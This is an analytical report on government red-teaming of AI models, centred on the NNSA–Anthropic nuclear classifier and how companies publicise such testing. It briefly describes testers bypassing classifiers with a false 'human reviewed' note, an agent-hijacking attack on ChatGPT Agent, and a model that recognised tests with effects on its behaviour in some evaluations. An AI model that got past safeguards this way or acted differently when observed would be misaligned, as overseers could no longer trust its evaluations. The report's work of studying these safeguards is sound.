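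A model's answers can raise the same legal problem as the questions. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate there, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a chatbot combined public facts in a similar way, its answer might also count as secret.

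Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because the subject is sensitive, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever gave the NNSA a dangerous answer. The company told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard. The NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators based on its red-teaming, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier with help from the national laboratories. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, when it was already running on some of Claude's traffic. The NNSA was still testing Anthropic's models at the time.

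### The indicator list and the synthetic prompts

Many dangerous facts about weapons are secret, so the NNSA could not give Anthropic a list of them, but it could describe the signs of a worrying conversation. If the chocolate cake recipe from the earlier example were a state secret, officials could tell the company to watch for people who ask about cocoa, melting and oven temperatures in one conversation, without revealing the quantities or the order of the steps.

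According to Anthropic, the list separates possible weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and the NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. That limit probably made the list less precise. Asking the company to watch for an exact oven temperature, for example, would reveal that temperature, so officials may have had to leave out some of the most telling signs.

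The NNSA could still use its secret knowledge when it checked the classifier. It gave Anthropic example prompts, which the company used to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This arrangement lets officials tell a company that a label is wrong without explaining why.

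According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, an Anthropic spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for generating synthetic prompts instead of using customers' conversations. The company could show the NNSA the full text of these prompts without the risk of exposing a customer.

This protects users only while Anthropic and the NNSA are developing the classifier. Once deployed, the classifier runs on customers' real conversations, and Anthropic does not explain in its post whether it would pass flagged conversations to the government.

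### What the test results show

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop.

Anthropic does not report how many of the prompts were harmless, but the percentages imply an approximate number. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was only slightly above 300, between 80 and 90 prompts were harmless.

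Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have had a 43% chance of passing Anthropic's test without a single false alarm (0.99 to the power of 85). By the usual statistical convention, which rules out rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, a clean result on 85 prompts suggests only that the true rate is below about 3.5%. An evenly split set, with 150 harmless prompts, would have lowered that limit to about 2%.

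Anthropic nevertheless took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is a stronger conclusion than the test can support.

The detection rate is based on more prompts, about 230, which puts the true rate at roughly 91% to 97%. But all these ranges assume that the synthetic prompts resemble what users type. Anthropic found that its test prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

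The results could also be too favourable if Anthropic tested the classifier on prompts already used to improve it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic does not mention keeping a separate set of prompts for the final test.

The 96% accuracy figure is the least informative of the results, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, the classifier would be 97.4% accurate on a set where half the prompts were harmful and 99.5% accurate on one where a tenth were.

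### A million conversations

Harmful conversations are presumably far rarer in real traffic than in Anthropic's test. As a hypothetical example, 10 out of 1,000,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects might be harmful. If the classifier detected 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would flag 9 or 10 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,050 would be correct.

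In this example the classifier labels 99% of conversations correctly, which is higher than its accuracy in the test. A classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.999% correctly without catching anyone.

The table varies only the false-alarm rate. The top row uses the highest rate reasonably compatible with Anthropic's test.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
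|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | About 35,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 3,700 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 12 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch an average of 0.5 more harmful conversations. Lowering the false-alarm rate would affect reviewers' workload far more. Reviewing 10,000 flags at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work.

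To reduce this burden, Anthropic uses a second automated step, called hierarchical summarization, that looks at several flagged conversations together. The company found it useful when events in the Middle East, probably the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. The classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations, and the second step identified them as discussions of the news.

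If this second step cleared 99% of the harmless flags in the example and kept 95% of the harmful ones, about 100 harmless and 9 harmful conversations would remain, which one person could read in just over a day. Anthropic has not published the real rates for either step. The Middle East episode suggests that the false-alarm rate varies and may rise when public interest in nuclear weapons is highest.

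Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works outside the test is that it caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But their prompts were deliberately concerning and may have been easier to spot than a cautious adversary's. Catching them also does not show how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

Someone trying to build a weapon would have reason to disguise the request. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that government testers could completely bypass other classifiers it had built by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the material. The company fixed that weakness. Its post on the nuclear classifier does not describe a similar attack by the NNSA, so the 94.8% is best read as the detection rate for people who are not trying to disguise their requests.

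The classifier is also limited to the traffic it monitors. In August 2025 it was an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", and Anthropic did not give the percentage. If it was 20%, a classifier that detected 95% of the harmful conversations it monitored would have caught 19% of all harmful conversations. Someone who had many such conversations would be more likely to be caught, unless the classifier kept missing the way they phrased their requests.

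### The dispute over its value

Two months after the announcement, Gault (2025) questioned whether the classifier addressed a real danger in the WIRED report *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, and a state does not need a chatbot to build a bomb. North Korea built its first weapons before such chatbots existed.

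The objection is convincing for states, which can employ physicists and have the money to make or buy nuclear material. A small group has neither, so a chatbot might add more to its knowledge. But the group would still need the material, which no chatbot can supply. The classifier is therefore unlikely to be what prevents such a group from building a working bomb. It might be more useful for detecting that someone is trying to build one.

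Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They require far less design knowledge than nuclear weapons and don't require bomb-grade material. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism, told Axios in 2024 that the government needed to test for "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic says the classifier detects conversations about nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether the NNSA's list covers radiological weapons.

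Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, objects on different grounds. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's summary of the WIRED report, she considers Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

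Khlaaf is right that Claude cannot repeat a secret it never encountered. But Phillips had no secrets either, and the government still thought his combination of public facts worth classifying. A model that has learned from much of the published physics literature might manage something similar. The case also supports the critics in one respect, because if an undergraduate could do this in 1976 with a library, a chatbot may provide little uplift. A design on paper is also still far from a working weapon.

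The results of the NNSA's red-teaming would help settle this disagreement. Khlaaf's argument would fail if Claude had given NNSA staff useful answers that an ordinary search would not have turned up. Otherwise, the classifier would be a precaution against later models.

The WIRED report also notes that outsiders cannot check the company's claims. As with the biology tests, the need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold the prompts than to withhold the figures. Anthropic could publish the number of harmless prompts in the test, the share of traffic the classifier monitors and the number of mistaken flags without revealing much about nuclear weapons.

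Anthropic replied to the critics that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier is an example. This is a fair defence of a precaution that requires fairly few resources, especially as models have improved a great deal since the NNSA began its tests. But it does not address the complaint about verification, and the precaution's value is hard to judge without some estimate of the risk.

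### Whether the method carries over to biology

Anthropic hoped that other security fields could copy the partnership. Some parts of the method would be easy to reuse in biology. A government biologist could write example prompts, a company could generate hundreds more, and the two could correct the labels together without exposing secrets or customer data. Reviewing flagged conversations in groups as a second step would also work for any subject.

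The indicator list is harder to copy for biology. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for detailed help with a nuclear weapon design, because professional weapon designers work on classified systems, so the topic alone reveals a lot. In biology, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about the same virus with different intentions, and indicators drawn from the text of a conversation may not capture that difference. The government also has less secret information about biology to contribute.

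Legitimate use is also far more common in biology, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose there are 100,000,000 conversations about biology, a hundred times as many as in the nuclear example, and still only 10 harmful ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000,000 harmless conversations, and only one flag in roughly 105,000 would be correct. The actual false-alarm rate would probably be higher than for nuclear questions, since more harmless conversations would look suspicious.

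If the classifier blocked conversations instead of only flagging them for review, some of those million mistakes would deny answers to students and doctors who needed them. Anthropic already uses classifiers to block some biology requests. The company's plan for its stricter safeguards combines real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards, and it exempts some users from the restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model with different restrictions. Anthropic says that Fable 5, the version for general use, blocks high-risk work in fields including biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted but is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

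These arrangements address the problem of intent by checking who the user is, which no indicator list can do. But legitimate researchers whom the company has not vetted lose access to help that vetted researchers get.

A biological version of the nuclear classifier might look more like Anthropic's approach to chemistry. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company blocks high-priority chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use and monitors for other chemical risks. A biological indicator list could work the same way if government experts limited it to the few topics that hardly any legitimate researcher asks about. It would miss attackers who asked only ordinary-looking questions, but it would produce far fewer false alarms than a list that tried to cover all dangerous biology.

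### Adoption by other companies

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that also helped to fund the trial with 153 novices. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but Anthropic describes the project as a blueprint for developers to build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so another company might still need the agency's cooperation, and perhaps its own secure environment for testing.

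Anthropic did not name any company that had agreed to adopt the classifier, and it is unclear whether any has done so since. Adoption matters because someone Anthropic catches can move to another company's chatbot. Even if every large company adopted it, the classifier would do little about open-weight models, because users can run them without it.

### What happened in 2026

The NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after the change of administration in January 2025, but its status has been uncertain since 27 February 2026. That day, after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. At the time, Claude was available at Lawrence Livermore, which the NNSA oversees, and at Lawrence Berkeley, another Energy Department laboratory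 (Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026)).

A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* mentions the classifier but does not report whether the joint work had stopped. The outcome of the review is also unclear. NNSA staff have to run Claude to red-team it, so officials could easily have counted the tests as a use, even though testing the model is different from relying on it for government work.

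Anthropic's documents do not make clear whether the NNSA stopped testing its models. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, but did not name them in that passage. The card for Opus 5, released five months after Trump's order, has sections on chemical and biological risk but none on nuclear risk. The NNSA may have stopped testing Anthropic's models by then. But the card's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, which could also explain the omission, and Anthropic had never published the NNSA's findings.

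The federal break with Anthropic had at least one exception. The White House approved an arrangement for the company to keep supplying Claude to the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The NSA is separate from the NNSA, so the arrangement shows only that exceptions were possible.

In 2026 the NNSA, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services, authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, the legal category that includes weapons design. This gives the agency a better place to run AI models. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency will use the environment to support the administration's AI programme for science, but does not mention Anthropic or safety testing.

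Anthropic could keep the classifier running without the NNSA's help, because it built the software and had already received the list. But it would need the NNSA to update the list or to find out whether a newer Claude model could answer questions that the 2024 models could not.

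## How companies presented the testing to the public

Anthropic published a short and a long announcement of its nuclear classifier in August 2025. In the short one, it called the project "first-of-its-kind", reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, and wrote that the classifier seemed to work well on real conversations. It hoped the partnership would serve as a "blueprint" for other developers. Anthropic explained only in the long one, on its research blog, that the test prompts were synthetic, that the classifier was experimental and covered only part of Claude's traffic, and that it had wrongly flagged some conversations about current events.

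The short version links to the long one, where these caveats are easy to find, but readers who don't follow the link will see the praise without most of them. Neither version includes the results of the NNSA's red-teaming.

### OpenAI's posts and its biodefense plan

In its June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. A month later it released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as having High capability. OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "partner closely" with CAISI and UK AISI and had worked with Los Alamos, but it gave no results from any of them.

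OpenAI was more candid about its own tests, which it said relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict misuse. It also said that its leadership decides whether to release a High-capability model, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. It did not describe any role for government testers in that process.

OpenAI and Anthropic published much more detailed posts on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI published a short post the same day. Anthropic wrote that the government teams had "materially improved" its security. OpenAI called the work one of the deepest collaborations of its kind between government and industry. Both companies described specific weaknesses to support their praise.

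OpenAI's most precise example concerned hacking. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. It gave no comparable attack success rate or repair time for the biological safeguards.

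By May 2026, OpenAI was citing its government partners in support of a new programme. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered vetted developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, and opened the model to selected government and allied users. The first developers included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI mentions the government testing in the background section, where it names CAISI, UK AISI, Los Alamos and the Frontier Model Forum as partners. It adds that the findings of outside testing groups "help validate and inform our approach", but does not report any of them.

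OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) followed on 4 June. This nine-page plan has five parts: access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, preparedness and measurement. In the last part, OpenAI refers to the government testers as "government AI safety institutes" and "national laboratories". It does not name CAISI, UK AISI or Los Alamos anywhere in the plan, so readers have to go to the May announcement for its claims about them.

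The plan calls for "credible measurements" that distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress, and OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings where this is safe. Its references to government testing include no measurements, so they do not meet that standard. OpenAI also asks governments to pay for testing facilities and modernise how they buy technology. Both changes could help biodefense and also help OpenAI sell to governments.

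### Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Microsoft published its statement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, on 5 May 2026, the day NIST announced the new CAISI agreements. In it, Natasha Crampton called testing essential to "trust and confidence" in advanced AI and compared it to checking airbags, seatbelts and brakes. She did not mention biology or how long the testers would have with a model. Microsoft had just signed its agreement, so it had no results to report, but it promised to share what it learned.

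Google DeepMind had less excuse for giving no results. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said it had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models, but they reported no findings from those two years. The research agreement they announced provides for joint publications but does not list biology among its topics. Tom Lue, a vice president at the company, confirmed in a LinkedIn post its partnership under the American agreement of May 2026, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

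xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) relied on a private tester, LatchBio, and did not mention CAISI, with which xAI had signed an agreement four months earlier. LatchBio gave models 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, for example in a mislabelled file. xAI's Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of a separate set of harmless tasks. xAI emphasised that no other model had scored above 50% on both. The figures it published also show that Grok failed to refuse about two in five of the hazardous tasks.

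Meta, which had no known agreement with CAISI, included an outside tester's unfavourable conclusion in the opening summary of its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta's follow-up found effects on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta also disclosed that, without safeguards, it rated the model as high-risk for chemical and biological misuse. A technical report has more room for such findings than a press statement does, but the summary covered Apollo's finding in only a few lines.

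The table shows what companies disclosed about three awkward subjects when they announced or cited government testing. "None" means the company identified no unresolved problem, though there may have been one.

| Announcement | Length of testing | Unresolved problems | Described as voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on biology, June 2025 | Not given | None | No |
| Anthropic on nuclear questions, August 2025, long version | A year of red-teaming before the classifier | Ambiguous conversations in real traffic | Yes |
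| OpenAI on CAISI and UK AISI, September 2025 | UK AISI: from May, continuing | None | Yes |
| Anthropic on CAISI and UK AISI, September 2025 | "Over the past year" | An automated attack it was still learning from | Yes |
| Isaac and Larter, December 2025 | Since November 2023 | None | No |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Not given | None; testing had just begun | No |
| OpenAI on Rosalind Biodefense, May 2026 | Not given | None | No |
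| OpenAI's biodefense plan, June 2026 | Not given | None | No |

None of the companies said how many days testers had with a finished model before release. The word "voluntary" implies that a company may stop taking part, but no company stated that it could do so without notice or explanation.

### Testers named without their conclusions

AI companies often cite government testers without saying what they found. Such statements would be true whatever the results. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, in its entry on external evaluations, lists UK AISI, CAISI and METR as organisations that have tested the company's models, but does not give their conclusions. OpenAI did the same in June 2025 and again in the Rosalind announcement.

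Lists of partners can also make different kinds of work look like a single endorsement. Of the four partners OpenAI named in May 2026, CAISI and UK AISI test its models, and Los Alamos studied how novices used one of them. The fourth, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, so its inclusion is not evidence that anyone outside the industry has checked OpenAI's safeguards.

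The companies also describe tests of their own products as a contribution to national defense. Anthropic wrote that its work with the NNSA showed how government and industry could "enhance national security". Such testing can do so, but it mostly reduces a danger that the product creates. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1% without chatbots, 1.2% with unprotected chatbots and 1.05% with protected ones. The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk, but an attack is still more likely than it would be without chatbots.

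Some of the work could reduce the risk to below what it was before AI models added to it. If GPT-Rosalind helped scientists develop a vaccine sooner, the vaccine would protect people from diseases unrelated to AI. The NNSA also learns what models can do from its tests, and it can use that knowledge against threats that don't involve Claude. Companies would describe their contribution more accurately if they separated these benefits from the work of making their own chatbots safer.

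Microsoft's comparison with airbags fits the testing methods but not what the public learns. American law requires airbags in new cars, and a government agency publishes crash-test ratings that let buyers compare cars. Private testers such as LatchBio publish scores for how well named AI models refuse hazardous biological tasks, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI regularly publishes such ratings.

### Four claims compared with the public record

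Some of the companies' claims can be compared with evidence from other sources. In the table, "uncheckable" means the public record contains too little evidence to confirm or refute the claim.

| Claim | Public evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI had in-depth access to OpenAI's systems (OpenAI, September 2025) | UK AISI confirmed this, including non-public tools and details of safeguards | Supported |
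| The work with UK AISI substantially strengthened OpenAI's biological safeguards (OpenAI, September 2025) | OpenAI describes fixes, but gives no measurements from before and after | Partly supported |
| The nuclear classifier works well on real conversations (Anthropic, August 2025) | Anthropic gives examples, but no error rates from real traffic | Uncheckable |
| Outside testers' findings help validate OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, May 2026) | OpenAI cites no findings in the announcement | Uncheckable |

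The safeguards probably became stronger, as the second claim says. OpenAI attributed that judgement to UK AISI, which published a post about the same work that day and did not dispute it. But UK AISI did not repeat the judgement, and only welcomed the companies' accounts, confirmed the access and referred readers to the companies' websites for other details. How much stronger the safeguards became is therefore unknown.

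In the Rosalind claim, "inform" is well supported, because OpenAI had changed its safeguards in response to UK AISI's reports. "Validate" is a much stronger word, and the public results from OpenAI's named partners don't support it. UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the Los Alamos pilot was too small to show whether ChatGPT helped novices. OpenAI may have been referring to private results or other testers. If so, it could have summarised the findings.

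### Why governments publicise the partnerships

Governments have their own reasons to advertise these arrangements, so their praise is not fully independent confirmation of a company's claims. CAISI and UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so they depend on goodwill, and public thanks are an easy way to keep it. Publicity may also encourage other companies to join.

CAISI also had to show that it was useful to an administration that had been sceptical of AI safety work. In its announcement of 5 May 2026, NIST described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and cited its more than 40 evaluations. The centre's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it to expand its work "at a critical moment". Fall had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was forced out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S.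 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

British ministers also want investment. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* covers both AI security and plans for scientific datasets in fields such as fusion energy. As part of the wider partnership, DeepMind planned to open an automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026. Technology secretary Liz Kendall called the company "the perfect example" of what British and American technology collaboration could deliver, Computer Weekly reported. A government seeking a company's investment has some reason not to embarrass it over a test result.

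UK AISI and DeepMind gave their announcements matching titles. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions two years of collaboration and introduces the same research agreement as DeepMind's post. This is normal for a joint project, but it means the two posts are not independent sources.

None of this suggests that officials misrepresented the tests. UK AISI described its access in specific terms, and would have had good reason to object if the companies had exaggerated. It is harder to tell why the institute said nothing about OpenAI's progress on biology. The reason could be secrecy, courtesy or doubt.

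### How the press reported the announcements

Early coverage of the nuclear classifier relied heavily on Anthropic's account. Axios repeated the 94.8% detection rate and the absence of false positives, and compared the classifier to a spam filter, as Anthropic had. FedScoop was more careful and noted that the tool could flag innocent conversations.

Other outlets introduced mistakes. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) uses a conversation about building nuclear reactors as its example of a "concerning" one. This is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic described, because the company designed the classifier to distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy.

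TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reports that the classifier spots dangerous prompts with 96% accuracy, but that figure also covers harmless prompts. TechRadar also warned that people who asked about bombs might face "pointed questions", though Anthropic had described a monitoring tool and did not mention questioning anyone.

The main problem in May 2026 was that news coverage suggested CAISI could reject a model, which it has no power to do. Axios reported that the government was "deepening its oversight" of AI, and California Insider reported that companies would let it "vet" new models. But Axios also quoted a spokesperson as saying that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflected "updated MOUs", memoranda of understanding that usually have no legal force.

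The press may have chosen this wording because news outlets had reported a day earlier that the White House was considering an order that might require officials to clear new models before release. After those reports, the voluntary agreements were easy to mistake for the start of a compulsory system.

Fox Business mostly repeated the statements from NIST and Microsoft. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give models to both CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft had announced agreements with both, and Google DeepMind already worked with UK AISI. But neither NIST nor Microsoft had announced an agreement between xAI and UK AISI.

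### Reputation-building, and what publicity achieves

Heidy Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise about its nuclear classifier "security theater", and the phrase also applies to how companies present government testing more generally. Companies choose which tests to mention, when, and how to describe the results, and the governments involved rarely publish enough to correct them. A company could therefore get nearly the same credit whether the testing lasted three days or three months, and whether the results were good or bad.

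A company's announcement of a government partnership is useful evidence of good safeguards only if companies with poor safeguards are less likely to make one. Suppose half of all companies have good safeguards, and 90% of those companies and 80% of the others would announce a partnership. An announcement should then raise a reader's confidence that a company has good safeguards from 50% to only about 53%.

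Companies also have money at stake. In June 2025 OpenAI described safety and security as sectors that would "pencil out for investors". In September 2026, with a stock market listing possible for Anthropic, a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities in fields including biology, and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Citing the tests is a weak answer to someone who thinks the company is taking too much risk, because the results might support that view.

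But a company's claims can be true even if it wants good publicity, and some of the posts contain details that a company with nothing to report could not easily have written. In September 2025, Anthropic admitted that testers had got past its classifiers and that one attack had forced it to redesign its safeguards. These admissions were mildly embarrassing, which makes them more credible than a list of partners. The criticism that companies were trying to build their reputations is much more convincing when applied to the Rosalind announcement than to the September 2025 posts.

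Publicity can also create expectations that other companies have to meet. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's detailed system card and outside red-teaming for ChatGPT Agent as a model for the industry. Teran also asked how well the protections would withstand jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users. OpenAI partly answered the first question in its September post. The second is still open because UK AISI tested with account bans switched off.

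A company that publishes no safety report now attracts criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that after xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that the model was already showing worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented. By September 2026 xAI was publishing biosecurity scores, though there is no proof that the criticism was the reason. Criticism is a fragile way to enforce a norm because it depends on a competitor's staff and on journalists' interest.

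Outsiders can also compare companies' published claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined what companies had disclosed when they relied on safeguards to prevent misuse of capable models. It concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence, though not a complete case for safety. It also concluded that xAI's claims were dubious and that Google DeepMind had given almost no information. DeepMind's long relationship with UK AISI evidently did not make up for how little it disclosed about its own safeguards.

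A company's detailed announcements can later be used against it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* used the company's own account from September 2025 to show what the institute had lost. Without that account, outsiders would have known that the institute hadn't tested the model before release, but not that earlier tests had given it a chance to find weaknesses in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

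## What happens when a company or a government withdraws

Anthropic broke no law or published agreement when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The published terms do not cover how a party leaves, so the best evidence of how voluntary the testing is comes from cases where a party stopped cooperating. No party appears to have formally cancelled an agreement, but companies have released models without submitting them first. Governments have removed an official, cut off a supplier, forced a product off the market and asked companies to keep models from an ally.

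### Early access in Britain, 2024 and 2025

The first dispute was over the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in June 2023. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

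Clegg's objection has some merit, because testing would take 40 weeks if ten countries each wanted 20 business days with a model and took turns. But governments can test at the same time and share the work, as the American and British institutes did later that year. Meta's stated preference for the American institute also looks less convincing in hindsight, because by June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement.

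The companies that withheld models from British testers before release got some bad publicity but faced few other consequences. Britain could not penalize them because the testing was voluntary. Anthropic, one of those companies, soon let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

The complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a different promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had committed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a model card, which was short. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Time reported that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it.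 Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that UK AISI was among its testers.

Google had a case, because testing after release still counts as testing and the Seoul wording did not oblige it to let any government see a model first. But the parliamentarians were right that a safety report published weeks after launch is of little use to someone deciding on the first day whether to use the model. The episode did not visibly harm Google's standing with the UK government. Less than four months later, Google signed its research agreement with UK AISI, and the technology secretary praised the company.

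### CAISI's director and legal standing

A government can also weaken a testing arrangement. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI and lost the job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

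It is reasonable to worry about a tester with close ties to one of the companies it tests, but Burns removed the most obvious conflict of interest by giving up his shares. Officials presumably knew where he had worked when they chose him. If CAISI rules out people who have worked at a leading AI company, it loses many of the candidates who understand how these models work.

The change caused the administration little immediate trouble. Chris Fall took over, and the May agreements went ahead. But by November the centre again had no permanent director, and what happened to Burns may discourage well-qualified candidates.

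As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent basis in law, which made it easy for an administration to change. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed. Biden's administration created the centre, and Trump's renamed it and rewrote its duties, without a vote in Congress. A later commerce secretary could probably shrink it the same way, and the companies' agreements would achieve little if nobody was left to run the tests.

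The centre's budget of $10 million a year also limits it. If a specialist cost, say, $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing or laboratory work. Losing even three senior staff to the White House, as CAISI reportedly was about to, is serious for an organisation of that size.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute behind Burns's removal was about how the military could use Claude, not testing. Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to national security. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in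 May.

Anthropic lost government business and some standing among companies that work for the Pentagon because of its refusal. The government lost access to a tool that its laboratories were using, and it soon made an exception for the NSA. The break also left the NNSA's work on nuclear questions in doubt.

Anthropic nevertheless stayed in the testing scheme, and renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was in court against another part of the government. Both sides may have found the tests useful enough to keep them separate from the dispute. Anthropic, already in trouble with the Pentagon, may also have been unwilling to risk offending the Commerce Department. Events in June made the second explanation more plausible.

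### The June 2026 export controls

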